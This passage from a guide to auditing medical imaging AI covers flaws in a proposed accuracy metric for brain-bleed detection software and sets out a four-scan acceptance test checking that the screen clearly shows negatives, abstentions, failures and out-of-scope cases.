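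Hospitals should also be careful with one of the profile's proposed alarm measures, the "prevalence of correct results". It divides the number of accepted findings by the total number of accepted and modified findings. It leaves out added findings, so it would not fall however many bleeds the software missed.

Radiologists do not have to assess every AI result during routine reporting. For quality monitoring, IHE allows a hospital to treat uncorrected results as accepted. An unchecked negative would then look the same as one a radiologist had confirmed, which is another reason to review a random sample.

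### An acceptance test for buyers

An audit takes months, but a buyer can run the four-scan display check described earlier before signing a contract. The version here uses slightly different scans and gives a required message for each. The table is for a haemorrhage tool cleared for head CT without contrast in patients aged 22 or older.

| Input | Correct outcome | What the screen must show |
|---|---|---|
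| Sharp, complete head CT of a 70-year-old without a bleed | Negative | "Analysis complete: no bleed flagged", with the types of bleeding the software looked for |
| Head CT of a 70-year-old, badly blurred by movement | Abstention | "No result: image too blurred to assess", with advice to read the scan as usual |
| The first scan again, with the software disconnected during the analysis | Failure notice | "Analysis failed", with the time and whether the software will try again |
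| Sharp head CT of a 15-year-old | Out-of-scope notice | "Not analysed: patient is under 22" |

A radiologist who does not know which scan is which should record each scan's status from the screen. The product fails if any of the last three scans shows a blank panel or a message that the radiologist takes for a negative result. The buyer should look up all four results again a week later, in case the system has deleted the record of the failure.

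Some products cannot abstain and will return "no bleed flagged" for the blurred scan. The buyer can ask the manufacturer to add an image-quality check or assign that check to hospital staff. The hospital should repeat the test after every update to the AI software, the worklist program or the image viewer, since a change to any of them could cause the panel to appear blank again instead of showing a failure notice.
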